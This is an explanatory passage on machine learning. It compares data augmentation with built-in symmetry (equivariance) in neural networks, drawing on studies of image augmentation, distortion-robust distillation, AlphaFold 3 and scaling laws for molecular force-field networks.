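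Networks trained with the shared recipe were less invariant to the perturbations than those trained with the original recipe, yet they lost only 1.3 points on the smallest dataset and 0.4 on the largest. Augmentation therefore seems to help mostly by making the training images more varied, and less by making networks invariant. This fits the exchange rates between augmentation and real photographs, which also showed the advantage of augmentation fading as the amount of real data grew.

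Invariance sometimes hurt performance. On traffic signs, cropping without resizing scored 85.1%, compared with 80.3% for the original recipe. It also did better on three of four sets of chest X-rays and on both sets of satellite and aerial images, usually by about 0.2 to 2.5 points. On company logos it did worse, scoring 76.9% against the original recipe's 80.1%. These results give engineers some reason to choose mild augmentation when they don't yet know what a model will be used for.

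The need for augmentation also depended on training settings and network size. Random resized crops alone gave 49.6% on ImageNet with settings tuned for large datasets, but 78.7% with settings tuned for ImageNet. Earlier methods may have seemed to need augmentation partly because researchers had tuned every other setting with augmentation in use. Bigger networks also needed more augmentation. The gap between the original recipe and the best one without colour changes grew from 0.6 points in small networks to 1.5 in the largest, so a larger model can offset the benefit of a larger dataset.

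Practice has changed less than these results might suggest. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) still describes augmented views as a key component of most methods of this type, and the public recipe for DINOv3 keeps the colour changes and blur. An extra point of accuracy is worth having when the perturbations take little compute.

### Plentiful data without the right variation

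A large dataset can still contain very few examples of the conditions in which somebody will use the model. Few people post photographs with 90% of the pixels missing, but a faulty sensor may produce them. Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026), in *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, adapted a pretrained vision transformer to such images:

1. Make two copies of the pretrained network, a teacher and a student.
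2. Give the teacher a clean photograph $x$, and give the student a distorted version $\tilde{x}$.
3. Train only the student, so that its outputs for $\tilde{x}$ approach the teacher's outputs for $x$.

The student must match the teacher's summary of the whole image, its description of each patch, and the share of attention it gives to each patch. The teacher's outputs take the place of labels, much as a language model's own earlier answers do in consistency training. The researchers used about 130,000 photographs and three kinds of distortion: hiding 75% or 90% of the pixels, strong noise, and strong blur. They then fine-tuned the student on labeled distorted images.

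In most settings the student was more accurate than the same pretrained network fine-tuned directly on distorted images with the same labels. The clean photographs evidently help by letting the student learn what the damaged picture should have shown. But Alexis and colleagues trained a separate student for each distortion and tested it on that same distortion. The method is therefore useful when the kind of damage is known in advance, but the results don't show that it protects against other kinds.

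### Teaching a symmetry or building it in

Some variation follows an exact rule. When a molecule rotates, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. The energy is invariant, $f(g\cdot x) = f(x)$ for any rotation $g$, and the forces are equivariant, $f(g\cdot x) = g\cdot f(x)$. Augmentation can teach a network this rule by rotating the training molecules together with their force labels. The alternative is to design a network that always follows the rule, for example by giving it only the distances and angles between atoms, which rotation does not change.

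Augmentation usually teaches a network only an approximate rule for handling geometric changes to an image, such as shifts and rotations. *SEIS* (2026) introduces a score for how well a network's internal signals follow these changes, and training with them raised the score from about 0.45 to 0.62.

AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins and other biological molecules, relies on augmentation. Its final stage learns to move randomly displaced atoms back to their correct positions. For each training example, the large main part of the network runs once. The final stage, which takes much less computation, then trains on 48 copies of the structure, each with its own random rotation, shift and noise. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, report that the network did not need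 built-in rotation or translation symmetry, so they left it out to keep the design simple. OpenFold3, an open version from the AlQuraishi Laboratory (2026), still includes the random rotations and shifts.

AlphaFold 3 was far more accurate than many specialised programs, so a network can do very well without built-in symmetry. But this result does not show that augmentation is better, because Abramson and colleagues also changed many other parts of the design and published no version with built-in symmetry.

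Controlled comparisons mostly favour building a symmetry into the network over teaching it through augmentation. In *Scale-Equivariant Deep Learning for 3D Data* (2023), a network with built-in scale symmetry and no augmentation outlined brain tumours in scans with an average Dice score of 0.882, compared with 0.846 for an ordinary network with augmentation. The advantage was considerably larger with few training scans. Augmentation also helped the symmetric network, because enlarging or shrinking a scan blurs it slightly, and the built-in symmetry doesn't account for that blur.

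Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested the common objection that symmetry stops mattering once there is enough data and computation. They trained networks to predict the next positions of simulated objects that fall and collide, and compared an ordinary transformer with one that respects rotations, shifts and reflections exactly. With little data and thousands of passes through it, augmentation made the ordinary transformer as accurate as the symmetric one. With so much data that each example appeared only once, augmentation made no difference, and the symmetric transformer's loss was about half the ordinary one's for the same computation. That ratio stayed roughly constant as computation increased a thousandfold.

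In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found that the advantage grows. They trained four kinds of network to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms, using up to 34 million examples. For each kind of network, the loss fell with computation $C$ roughly as $C^{-\gamma}$, so a larger $\gamma$ means faster improvement.

| Network | Built-in rotation symmetry | $\gamma$ | Loss remaining after ten times the computation |
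|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 0.142 | 72% |
| EGNN | Yes, with simple directions | 0.173 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | Yes, with distances and angles | 0.255 | 56% |
| eSEN | Yes, with detailed directional features | 0.403 | 40% |

They also trained the ordinary network on 1% of the data for 100 passes. Without augmentation, it eventually overfitted. With random rotations, it improved at the same rate as a network that always trained on new molecules, but the gap between it and eSEN kept growing. Augmentation made up for the shortage of data but not for the network's lack of built-in symmetry.

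However, symmetry alone cannot explain all the differences in the table. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all have it, yet they differ from one another more than EGNN differs from the ordinary network. Much of eSEN's advantage probably comes from its richer description of directions. Both studies were also small. Brehmer and colleagues used at most about a millionth of the computation that went into the largest language models of 2024, and their symmetric network ran less efficiently on real hardware than the theoretical count of operations suggests. Engineers can rarely choose between built-in symmetry and augmentation for colour changes, blur or a cluttered background, because these follow no exact rule that could be built into a network.
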